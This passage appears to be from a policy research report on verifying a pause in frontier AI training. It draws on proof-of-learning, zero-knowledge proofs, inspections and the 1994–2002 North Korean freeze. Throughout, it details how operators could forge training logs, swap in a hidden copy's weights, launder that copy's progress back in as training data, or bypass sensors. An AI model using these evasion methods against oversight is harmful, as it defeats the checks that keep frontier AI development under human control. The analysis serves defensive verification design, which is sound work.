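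Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model honestly. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described a way to do it with less. The forger invents a series of closely spaced checkpoints that lead to the stolen weights, then slightly alters the training examples until real training on them barely moves the weights. When the checker repeats a segment, the result stays near the starting checkpoint, and so near the next false one that the difference falls within the allowance for rounding.

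Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery needed lenient settings. It worked when the weights could differ by 10% after 100 steps, but not when they could differ by only 1% after 10 steps. They also found forgeries that needed less computation and did not depend on such settings. One of these exploits the rule of checking the largest updates. The forger includes some genuine large updates, so the checker examines those and misses the false ones. Fang and colleagues could block all the known forgeries by judging each difference against the size of the update. They could not prove that no other forgery would work, and concluded that nobody could without a better theory of how training behaves.

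A forger can also lie about the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing some examples with others that produce almost the same weight updates. A log listing the substitutes would pass a check that allows for small differences.

Shavit's 2023 proposal applied the idea to rules on training rather than ownership disputes, which makes the problem harder. A thief forges a log to avoid the cost of training, so the check succeeds if forgery is expensive. Shavit notes that an operator hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of honest training. Unlike a thief, the operator also has the true transcript to work from.

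Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded by taking choices away from the operator. They calculate the random seed $s$ from the training examples $d_1, \dots, d_a$ themselves:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number that the operator picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the operator changes a single example, the whole order changes, so the operator cannot craft examples to suit the weights the model will have when it trains on them.

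A hold removes most of these choices, because the run has to start from the approved state and the operator has already committed to the remaining data, their order and the code. The operator made that commitment before the hidden copy had advanced, so it could not have designed the data to steer the run towards that copy. The danger comes from changes the operator makes during the hold. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrive in batches by calculating a new seed from each batch, and a reviewer could apply the same rule to data added during a hold.

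Repeating a segment confirms that the recorded code produces the recorded result, but not that the code performs only ordinary training. The code could decode weight changes from what looks like a data file and apply them, and re-execution would reproduce the same result. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data built to fool partial re-execution as an open problem. The reviewer therefore has to read any code that the operator changed during the hold and look for data that are not training examples.

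Baker and colleagues also changed the role of re-execution. In their scheme, it confirms that declared work is real, while sensors such as power meters check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. This second check resembles the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. Without it, an operator could train the approved run honestly and train something else on the spare chips, and the other run would not appear in any transcript.

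### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a run has $n$ segments, of which $m$ are false, and the reviewer repeats $k$ chosen at random. The first choice misses the false segments with probability $1 - m/n$. Later choices miss them with nearly the same probability, as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

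With 50 random checks among 1,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on small models. Their forger trained honestly for part of a run, then submitted copies of its last real checkpoint for the rest. With ten random checks and a tenth of the run missing, the formula predicts that at most 35% of forgeries will pass, and 31–49% did. With three-tenths missing, the prediction was 3%, and 2–4% passed. The checks were also necessary, because none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at identifying the false runs when the forger copied statistics from genuine training, such as gradient sizes.

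An operator needs to falsify only one segment to put a hidden copy's weights into the approved run, and the obvious choice is the one at the restart. If the reviewer repeats 50 of the 1,000 segments, chosen at random, it has only a 5% chance of catching the false one. It would have to repeat 950 to raise that chance to 95%. The reviewer should therefore always check the first segment after the hold, whatever else it samples.

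If the operator knows that the reviewer will check only the first segment, it can train honestly through that segment and swap the weights in the second. Later segments therefore need checking too, but random sampling is weak against a single swap. Cutting the run into shorter segments does not help, because the chance of catching one false segment is the share of the run that the reviewer repeats.

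A swap leaves another trace, because it changes the weights much more than ordinary training would. Choi and colleagues simulated a transcript that switched from one run of GPT-2, a small language model, to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between successive checkpoints jumped at the switch. Measuring that distance takes much less computation than repeating the training, so the reviewer could do it for every segment. With the hash tree, the reviewer could compare the same 300 random pieces of the weights in each checkpoint, reading about 19 GB per checkpoint instead of 15 TB.

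The size of the jump depends on how far the hidden copy has trained. In the earlier example, a copy running on 0.1% of the world's compute gained 11 days of training in a 60-day hold, the equivalent of 110 segments. Weights do not move in a straight line during training. If each segment's movement were unrelated to the one before, the jump would be about $\sqrt{110}$, or roughly ten, times the size of an ordinary segment's movement, which would stand out clearly.

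The operator could split it into smaller moves. Ten false segments, each with an extra movement as large as the honest one, would cover the distance. If the extra movement were at right angles to the honest one, each segment's total movement would be only about 40% larger than normal, and 50 random checks would catch the operator 39% of the time. With an extra movement a tenth as large, the segments would look normal, but the operator would need about 100 of them, and the random checks would almost certainly find one. The reviewer should therefore repeat the segments with the largest movements and a random selection of the others, because Fang and colleagues exploited the mistake of checking only the largest.

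The operator must not learn in advance which segments will be checked. Nguyen and colleagues select them using randomness that does not exist until after the operator has committed, such as the hash of a future block in a public ledger. They warn that if a fixed number of checks is announced one at a time, the operator will know after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest instead checking each segment independently with a small probability, so that every remaining segment might still be checked.

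### What the model remembers

Choi and colleagues found another sign of false checkpoints, which takes no retraining. Shortly after a model trains on an example, it predicts that example unusually well, and the effect then fades. They measure it as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unused examples} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where $d$ is an example, $W$ is a checkpoint and the loss scores how wrong the model's prediction is. In honest runs, $M$ was on average highest at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on the examples. In checkpoints that they invented by blending two real ones, the pattern disappeared. Testing 1% of the data would cost about 1.3% of the computing for the original run.

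The reviewer could use the same measure to look for hidden training during a hold, by testing each new checkpoint on the committed data that the approved run has not yet reached. If the hidden copy had trained on that data, a checkpoint from it would show memorization of some examples. An operator could avoid detection by training the hidden copy on other data. Choi and colleagues also found that the effect was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

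### Exact or approximate agreement

Two honest repetitions of a segment usually end with slightly different weights, for the same rounding reasons that affect answers to test questions. In training the differences also grow, because each step starts from the result of the last. Nguyen and colleagues measure the disagreement as

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert},$$

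where $w$ is the starting weights, $w'$ the committed result and $\hat{w}$ the repeated result. A perfect match gives 0. If the operator did no training and submitted the starting weights again, $e$ would be 1.

The reviewer must choose the largest $e$ to accept. Nguyen and colleagues repeated segments of their own honest run and set the limit at ten times the largest error they found. For one type of image model, these limits ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One forgery passed because 70% of its segment was genuine, which kept its error at 0.58, below the limit of 0.65. These models had at most 500,000 weights, so the figures are little guide to what a frontier run would need, but they show how loose a limit can become when the software is not reproducible.

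Even a tight limit on each segment may be too loose over a long run. If the operator can add an error equal to 1% of each segment's movement, always in the same direction, then after 1,000 segments the errors will have moved the weights by ten times the movement of one segment, which is about as far away as the hidden copy in the example. This is a worst case, because ordinary training would partly undo the errors, but every segment would still pass.

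Deterministic software removes the need for a limit here too, because the reviewer can compare hashes. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much it slowed training for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. The slowdown was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. An 8.2% slowdown would add about eight days to a 100-day run. Large runs often also split each layer across the chips in a server, and the deterministic settings available for traffic between those chips cut its speed by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to have a small effect on the whole run, because the chips can compute while they wait for data, but they have not tested it.

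Determinism also makes short checks practical. The operator can publish a hash of the training state every ten steps without keeping all those states, which would take up more than an exabyte (a million terabytes) over 100 days. When the reviewer asks for one of them, the operator recreates it by training again from the nearest saved checkpoint. Repeating ten steps takes 116 chip-days, or under three hours on 1,000 trusted chips. The trusted chips must add up their results in the same order as the full cluster did, so the transcript must record that order. For runs that are not exactly reproducible, Choi and colleagues suggest a similar method in which the operator retrains a chosen segment, saving checkpoints more often, and repeats the process until a segment is short enough to check.

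Faulty chips complicate exact comparison. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one undetected calculation error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A 2.4-hour segment on 100,000 chips takes 240,000 chip-hours, so it would contain between 2 and 24 such errors, and an honest operator would fail nearly every exact comparison. The same operator would fail a ten-step check between 3% and 24% of the time. The reviewer would have to trace each mismatch to a particular step and chip, then decide whether an accidental error could have caused it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because an operator could disguise deliberate changes as faults. A large change would be harder to disguise, so the distance between checkpoints is useful here too.

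### Are the committed weights the ones on the chips?

An operator could submit an accurate transcript of a run that uses only part of the cluster while the remaining chips train the hidden copy. Shavit's memory snapshots could expose this. Each chip hashes its slice of the weights at random moments, and when an inspector later collects a hash, the operator must produce the matching slice and a transcript of the training that led to it. If a chip was training the hidden copy, its slice would not match any point in the approved run.

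The reviewer needs to inspect only a sample of the chips. If a share $\varphi$ of them trained the hidden copy for $T$ days, and each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, a simplified version of Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect for a probability $p$ of finding one with an incriminating snapshot:

$$s = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\big(1 - \varphi\,(1 - e^{-fT})\big)}$$

If chips save one snapshot every ten days and 1% of them are used to cheat over a 30-day period, inspecting 314 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one snapshot from the cheating. Inspecting that many is manageable in a cluster of 100,000. But the operator would have to keep a transcript for every job on those chips, including small experiments, because a reviewer cannot tell from a slice of weights how large the run was.

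Existing chips do not take these snapshots, and Shavit warns that many older ones may lack the necessary security features. An operator with unlimited physical access could also defeat the software. Shavit argues that such attacks usually damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice, so the method depends on inspection visits.

Network taps offer similar evidence without changes to the chips. If a tap has hashed the gradients the servers exchange, the reviewer can check whether a repeated step would have sent the same data. The number of exchanges should also match the number of declared steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base their design on this idea, but they note that the software has no stable rule for arranging gradients on the cable, so someone would have to write one.

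### Proving the steps without revealing the weights

As with test answers, zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted machine that handles the operator's weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that they expect to add only 2–10% to the cost of training. It works as follows:

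1. Before training, the operator commits to a full description of a training step, the initial weights and the dataset.
2. During training, the chips calculate hash-tree roots for six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. Once these values are fixed, the reviewer picks steps at random, and individual numbers within them.
4. The operator repeats the chosen step on its own chips and gives the numbers to a proving program. The program confirms that they match the committed roots and that the arithmetic between them is right.
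5. The reviewer receives a proof of about 200 KB, which an ordinary laptop can check.

Most of the saving comes from sampling. The proving program checks only 4,605 numbers in each large matrix and does not repeat the training step. If at least 1% of the numbers in a matrix were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be at most about $10^{-20}$. Unlike FlashProve, the design checks the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, so it needs no whole-number version of the model.

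Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a model with 405 billion weights, with 1,024 chips doing the proving:

| What the operator proves | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| One complete training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

For the first step of a run, the design includes a special proof that ties the committed weights to real computation on examples the reviewer picks. The same procedure could be used for the first step after a hold is released, with the approved root in place of the initial weights. Later steps would need sampling, which again would be unlikely to catch rare false steps. If 1% of the steps were false, 1,000 random checks would miss them all only 0.004% of the time, but if one step in 100,000 were false, the same checks would catch one only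 about 1% of the time.

Each proof can also carry a running total of the computation so far, and the proof fails if the total exceeds a limit the operator accepted at the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed this for legal thresholds on training compute. It would suit hold points well, because the limit could be set to the amount of computation allowed before the next review.

Most of this protocol is still a plan. The researchers measured the slowdown from deterministic training, but their figures for hashing and proving are mainly estimates. Nobody has produced such a proof for the whole backward pass of a language model, even one with a million weights. The researchers say that failing to do so would force them to redesign the protocol, and they expect a working version to take about three years.

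The design also leaves out much of a frontier run. It covers dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but not mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. It does not cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several sites, or traffic between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues started with pretraining partly because they consider it the largest part of training compute. The estimates that Lambert cites suggest it no longer is, so the missing parts may matter more than the part the design covers.

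### When hidden progress returns as data

The checks so far are meant to detect weights that came from somewhere else. An operator can also bring back hidden progress through the training data, without swapping in other weights. Suppose a hidden copy of the model trains throughout a 60-day hold, becomes better at programming, and then writes a large collection of solved programming problems. After the hold, the operator adds these to the approved run's training data, and the approved model learns from them.

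The run really did start from the approved checkpoint, every segment matches when the reviewer repeats it, and the chips hold the committed weights. A zero-knowledge proof would also pass, because the operator followed the declared procedure on the declared data. The reviewer has to find the problem in the data, and how hard that is depends on how the operator introduces them:

| How the hidden copy's outputs enter the run | Check that could reveal them | How the operator could avoid it |
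|---|---|---|
| Mixed secretly into the committed data | Repeating the affected segments | Confine them to very few segments |
| Presented as the approved model's own attempts at tasks | Running the approved model again with the same random seeds | Use the hidden copy only to select genuine attempts |
| Presented as new work by people | Records of who wrote it and when | False records |
| Posted online and then collected as ordinary web text | A ban on material dated after the stop | False dates |

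Secret additions to the training data are the easiest to detect. The operator committed to its dataset at the stop, before the hidden copy made any progress, so that dataset cannot contain the copy's outputs. Choi and colleagues tested this kind of addition by training a GPT-2 model with undeclared data in one segment of the run. Memory tests found nothing, because the checker did not know which examples to test. Repeating the segment revealed the difference in both cases they tried: extra data from the same source, half as large as the declared data, and extra data from a different source, 5% as large. If training were exactly reproducible, any addition would make the repeated segment fail to match the original.

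The reviewer still has to repeat the segment that contains the added data. A fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens, as in the earlier example, is 0.0005% of a run on 20 trillion tokens. If the operator put all of it into one of 1,000 segments, a reviewer who repeated 50 segments at random would have a 5% chance of finding it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data in a few segments.

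Checking that individual training examples belong to the committed dataset has the same limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if a run used 10% more data than declared, 49 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding an undeclared example. If the extra data were 100 million tokens in 20 trillion, the same formula gives about 920,000 checks for a 99% chance.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the data do not exist when the operator makes its commitment, so the methods of Choi and colleagues do not apply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline an extension in which the operator also commits to the random seed for each attempt. The approved weights and the seed determine what the model writes, so the reviewer can rerun an attempt and see whether the output matches. If the hidden copy had written 1% of the attempts, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance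 of finding at least one of them. The transcript must record which version of the weights produced each attempt, since training can use attempts that are dozens of updates old.

The hidden copy could influence the run even if it generated none of the attempts. The operator could generate 1,000 genuine attempts at each task, use the hidden copy to pick the best, and train only on that one. Every attempt would pass the check. To prevent this, the reviewer could supply the seeds, and the agreement could require a committed program to choose which attempts to keep. If a second model scores the attempts, the operator would also have to commit to that model before the hold begins. The hidden copy could still have written the tasks, so any tasks added during the hold need the same scrutiny as other new data.

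None of these methods can establish who wrote a piece of text. If the operator says it paid engineers to write 50,000 worked solutions during the hold, the reviewer can ask for contracts, payment records and drafts, and interview some of the engineers. A company might find it hard to fake all of this, but a state could probably do it.

The safest rule is therefore to freeze the data from the stop until the next hold point. For pretraining, this would be a small burden on the operator, which usually has the data ready. For reinforcement learning, the operator could continue with its committed tasks and scoring programs, and submit new ones for the following interval. The rule would exclude some legitimate data, but the reviewer could check dates and hashes instead of trying to establish who or what wrote the data.

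The reviewer could also watch how quickly the model improves once training restarts. Jia and colleagues' method already includes checking for unusual changes in the model's error on data it has not trained on. A second, smaller evaluation a week after the restart would show whether scores on dangerous tasks had risen faster than the added computation would normally explain. An operator could avoid a sudden rise by blending in the hidden copy's data slowly, but recovering that copy's progress would then take longer. A fast rise would not prove cheating, because better training methods developed during the hold could have the same effect.

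## What do inspectors on site add, and what follows an alarm?

Most of the checks so far depend on equipment inside the operator's building. A power meter measures only the cable it is clamped to, and a network tap misses any traffic that takes another route. An operator could bypass the reviewer's instruments by running a second cable around them, without touching any of them. Someone the reviewer trusts has to inspect the site to rule that out.

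### What a person has to see

Inspectors would trace the power and network cables from the chips to the sensors and look for any cables that bypass the sensors. They would repeat this check at random times, since moving a cable takes minutes. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to show that none leave. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests checking chips for tampering as well, and comparing inspection results with the site's usage reports.

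Inspectors also need to witness the reference recordings used to teach a monitor what permitted work looks like. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor will miss hidden training later. An inspector can prevent this by disconnecting a rack from the training network, having its memory wiped, loading the declared software and supplying the prompts.

It is harder to show that the committed hash came from the live system. A hash sent remotely shows only that the operator had some file. An inspector present when training stops can pick chips at random, have them write out their slices of the weights immediately, and hash those slices on a machine the reviewer brought. The operator's software still writes out the slices, so it could substitute numbers prepared in advance. Setting a short deadline and re-running the last few training steps would each make this harder.

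*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* divides physical checks by how often they are needed. Guards and sensors continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, how the taps are connected, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors examine seals and simple electrical parts at random. No inspection is enough to make a processor from the other side's factories trustworthy, so each party relies only on chips made in its own country.

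### Seals, cameras and gates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has decades of experience with on-site inspection. Its inspectors rely heavily on seals. A seal is meant to show a trace if anyone opens and recloses it, though it doesn't keep people out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard for AI hardware, on the grounds that detecting tampering is a more realistic goal than making it impossible.

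In a switched-off cluster, inspectors could seal the rack doors and seal the circuit breakers in the open position. At 64 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,560 racks. If the operator broke the seals on 16 racks to use 1,000 chips, inspectors who checked a random 5% of racks each day would have a 56% chance of finding a broken seal on the first day and a more than 99% chance within a week.

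Cameras cover areas where people have to keep working, and gate monitoring covers whatever leaves the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years under that treaty, inspectors could wait outside certain former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, but they could not enter the factories or the trucks.

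Together, these measures give inspectors what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Inspectors measure the material once and can then rely on that measurement as long as seals and cameras provide an unbroken record. If the record breaks, they have to measure again. Whitlock gives the example of Canadian-designed reactors that refuel while running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in a storage pool, so automatic counters track it until then.

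A few inspectors can do this work at many sites. The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

### The North Korean freeze, 1994–2002

The closest precedent for a verified hold is the freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. Inspections in 1992 suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to stop work at five facilities in return for two new power reactors, and fuel oil until the reactors were ready. The five facilities were a small working reactor, a plant that made its fuel, a reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction.

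GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the monitoring worked. Inspectors arrived on 23 November 1994 and confirmed within days that the three working plants had shut down and that construction had stopped. They sealed equipment throughout the plants and checked the seals often. Where North Korea refused seals, they visited with between 20 minutes' and an hour's notice. They photographed the unfinished reactors at the start, then returned a few times a year to compare new pictures with the old ones. The IAEA also ran 15 cameras around the clock. Two or three inspectors at a time were enough for this work.

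The frozen plants still needed some work, as a paused cluster would. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1998) records several requests from North Korea. The IAEA accepted an oil-fired boiler at the reactor site, provided inspectors could visit the buildings involved. It allowed maintenance at the reprocessing plant while inspectors watched. But it objected when North Korea proposed moving 8,000 fresh fuel rods, enough to load the whole reactor, into the reactor building.

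The reprocessing plant's mixers were harder to monitor. North Korea insisted on running them briefly each month so that they would still work if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs but could not be sure there were no others. The IAEA wanted sensors that detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals, and North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996. More than three years later, in August 1999, the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1999) reported that the first part of the system was in place.

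The monitoring achieved its main purpose. GAO reported in 1998 that the IAEA was confident that operations and construction had ceased at all five facilities. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* estimates that, without this halt, the working reactor could have made about 6 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one weapon, and the two unfinished ones 276 kg, enough for 55.

Monitoring was incomplete even inside the declared sites. North Korea never let the IAEA put instruments on the reprocessing plant's waste tanks, which held evidence of past plutonium production. It also restricted access to some support buildings, and inspectors could not establish how many parts it had already made for the unfinished reactors.

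The largest gap was outside those sites. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb that needs none of the five frozen facilities. The IAEA conceded in its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) that it "never had the complete picture" of the country's nuclear activities. Similarly, inspectors monitoring a training hold could confirm that the declared cluster had stopped, but not that work had stopped everywhere else.

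The end came within three weeks. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the sequence:

| Date in December 2002 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | North Korea announces that it will lift the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 | It cuts most of the seals at the working reactor |
| 22 | It cuts the seals and disables the cameras at the pool holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods |
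| 23–24 | It does the same at the reprocessing plant, and cuts seals at the fuel plant |
| 27 | It tells the inspectors to leave |
| 31 | The last two are due to depart |

PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor by 26 December. The seals and cameras had made the violation immediately obvious to the world, but they could not prevent it.

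### Where a data centre differs from a reactor

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can restore continuity of knowledge for nuclear material by measuring it again, but they can't do this for model weights. If someone removes a fuel rod, a later count will be one short. After North Korea cut the seals, the IAEA could still say how to restore continuity of knowledge, which was to put the equipment back and remeasure the material. If the cameras in a room storing weights fail for an hour, inspectors can count the drives and recompute every hash, but they won't learn whether someone copied the weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

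The gate is also much harder to watch. Inspectors at a missile factory could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but a drive that holds the full training state fits in a pocket and gives off no detectable radiation.

Chips are more like plutonium than model weights are, because chips are scarce, countable and impossible to copy. Seals, cameras and gate searches therefore provide much better evidence that 100,000 chips stayed in place than that the weights stayed in place.

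A cluster can also restart much faster than a reactor. North Korea expected to need one or two months to restart its reactor, which left some time for diplomacy. An operator that expelled the inspectors could reload the training state and resume the run the same day, so the reviewer's governments would have to decide on their response before the hold began.

### Inspection terms in a draft treaty

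The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has the most detailed terms for inspecting AI clusters. It is also the source of the 16-chip limit in the studies of hidden networks. The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, so it has no hold points for frontier models, but its rules for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations come close to a hold point. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve such a run in writing before it starts. The treaty's technical body can then demand checkpoints and order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue.

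Every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would be under continuous on-site verification. The permitted methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared work. If these could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would have to verify that they stayed off. Operators would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an operator could not write off 1,000 chips as faulty and use them elsewhere.

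The terms for suspected hidden sites are weaker. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year. North Korea had at most an hour to admit inspectors to its declared plants. A day is long enough to stop a hidden job and erase it, although officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site before inspectors are admitted. More seriously, every member of an executive council must approve each of these inspections. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and requiring the technical body to give them everything it learns.

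### What the strongest audits would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The levels differ mainly in how much deception the auditors could detect.

| Level | Basis for the findings | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests, largely relying on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment |
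| 2 | Months of direct evidence from sampled areas | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Continuous access to all the company's activities | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or chip supply |
| 4 | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, and destructive tests on sample hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A reviewer checking a hold would need level 4, because the reviewer must assume that a well-resourced operator will exploit any opening. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. They thought level 4 might be possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but were unsure of the date. Level 1, their recommended starting point for frontier AI in general, would not detect a hidden run.

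### Protecting the operator's secrets

Inspectors from a rival state could steal confidential information or plant a device to collect it. Brundage and colleagues list protections that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using monitored devices it supplies. "Clean teams" see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. Different auditors can examine different parts of the operation, and contracts can make them liable for leaks. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site and let especially sensitive sites rely more on automated checks.

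These protections are probably enough for most of the work in a hold. An inspector who checks seals, counts chips and traces cables learns how the cluster is laid out, but nothing about how the model works. Searching inspectors on the way in and out would protect the operator, and searching staff the same way would protect the reviewer.

Code is harder to protect, because an inspector can memorise a valuable training method and explain it to a colleague at home. The draft treaty would give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data for the runs it monitors. It would also require the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This seems to conflict with another article, which denies countries access to models they did not train. An operator could reasonably refuse such terms. For a hold, it would be better to let only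 a clean team review code, in a sealed room, and to limit the review to code that changed during the pause.

### Twelve thousand false alarms an hour

Continuous monitoring would also produce many false alarms. In Kimpson's test of a current sensor, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of watching an idle chip. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8.35} \approx 12{,}000$$

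false alarms an hour. If the errors were independent, one would arrive about every 0.3 seconds. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 67,000 an hour. Even 300 would be far too many for inspectors to follow up in person. Monitoring a random 500 chips would cut the expected number to about 60 an hour.

Grouping the alarms would help much more. A hidden run needs many chips at once, so the reviewer could ignore single alarms and respond only when several chips in a rack raise one within the same minute. With 64 chips in a rack, the average number of false alarms per rack per minute is $\mu = 0.128$. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least $k$ occur in a given minute is

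$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^j}{j!}.$$

Across all the racks in the cluster, this gives:

| Alarms needed in one rack within a minute | False alerts in a 60-day hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 4 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 0.7 |

In practice, errors would not be fully independent, because a software update or a cooling fault might set off thousands of monitors together. The average number of alarms could stay the same, but they would come in bursts that meet any rule requiring a group of alarms. The reviewer could treat each burst as one incident and look for a shared cause, as long as it also checked that the operator was not using the bursts to hide training.

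An operator could get around the rack rule by using one chip in each of 1,000 racks, so the reviewer would need a second rule based on how long each chip spends in alarm. An idle chip would raise about three false alarms a day, presumably brief, while a chip that trained all day should be in alarm for most of it.

### From an alarm to a finding

Even when alerts are rare, a single alert is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator is training in secret, and the monitors would detect such training 90% of the time. If there are 0.7 false alerts per hold on average, an honest operator has about a 50% chance of setting off at least one. An alert then raises the probability of cheating only to about 9%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

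*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn its typical false alarms. It also calls for both sides to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive checks that reliably ends by attributing the problem to error or to malice. For a hold, the series might be:

1. Within minutes, software compares the alert with the rack's power meter, the job log and the network taps.
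2. Within an hour, an inspector goes to the rack, checks the seals and cables, and replaces the sensor.
3. If the alert continues, the inspector disconnects the rack from the network but leaves its power on, so that the memory survives. Computers in a sealed room then compare the memory with the declared work.
4. The rack stays out of use while the operator provides records and an explanation.
5. If the explanation fails, the reviewer reports the evidence to the governments, which decide whether the operator broke the agreement.

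Isolating the rack before asking for an explanation matters because formal procedures are slow. The draft treaty gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Scher and colleagues set the five-day limit to be faster than the ten days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is still more than a third of a 14-day hold, but the operator gains nothing from the delay if the suspect chips are already out of use.

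The IAEA also distinguishes an anomaly from a violation. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that the declared plutonium did not match the waste. According to the IAEA, the agency asked for more information and access to two sites, then formally demanded a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused. On 1 April the agency's board, made up of member states, declared the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Having inspectors report the mismatch and leaving the board to decide what it meant kept technical staff out of a political judgement, but the process took most of a year.

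In December 2002, the IAEA reported that it was "unable to verify" that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material, but it did not find that diversion had taken place. Reviews of a training pause also need an "unable to verify" result, because the evidence will sometimes be too poor to show either compliance or cheating.

### Deterring an operator that has to stay hidden

A reviewer does not need to detect every attempt if the operator is afraid of being caught. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows a rule from cryptography for opponents who will cheat only if they can do so secretly. Cheating doesn't pay when

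$$p\,C > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection, $C$ the cost to the operator of being caught and $G$ its expected gain. If being caught would cost four times as much as the operator hopes to gain, a detection chance above 25% is enough. But if the operator swaps the weights in just one segment of the resumed run, and random re-execution has a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain.

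Repeated checks help because the operator has to evade all of them. A 5% chance of detection each day gives about a 95% chance over 60 days if each day's check is independent of the others. The checks may not be independent, because a disguise that defeats the sensor on the first day will probably still work on the sixtieth.

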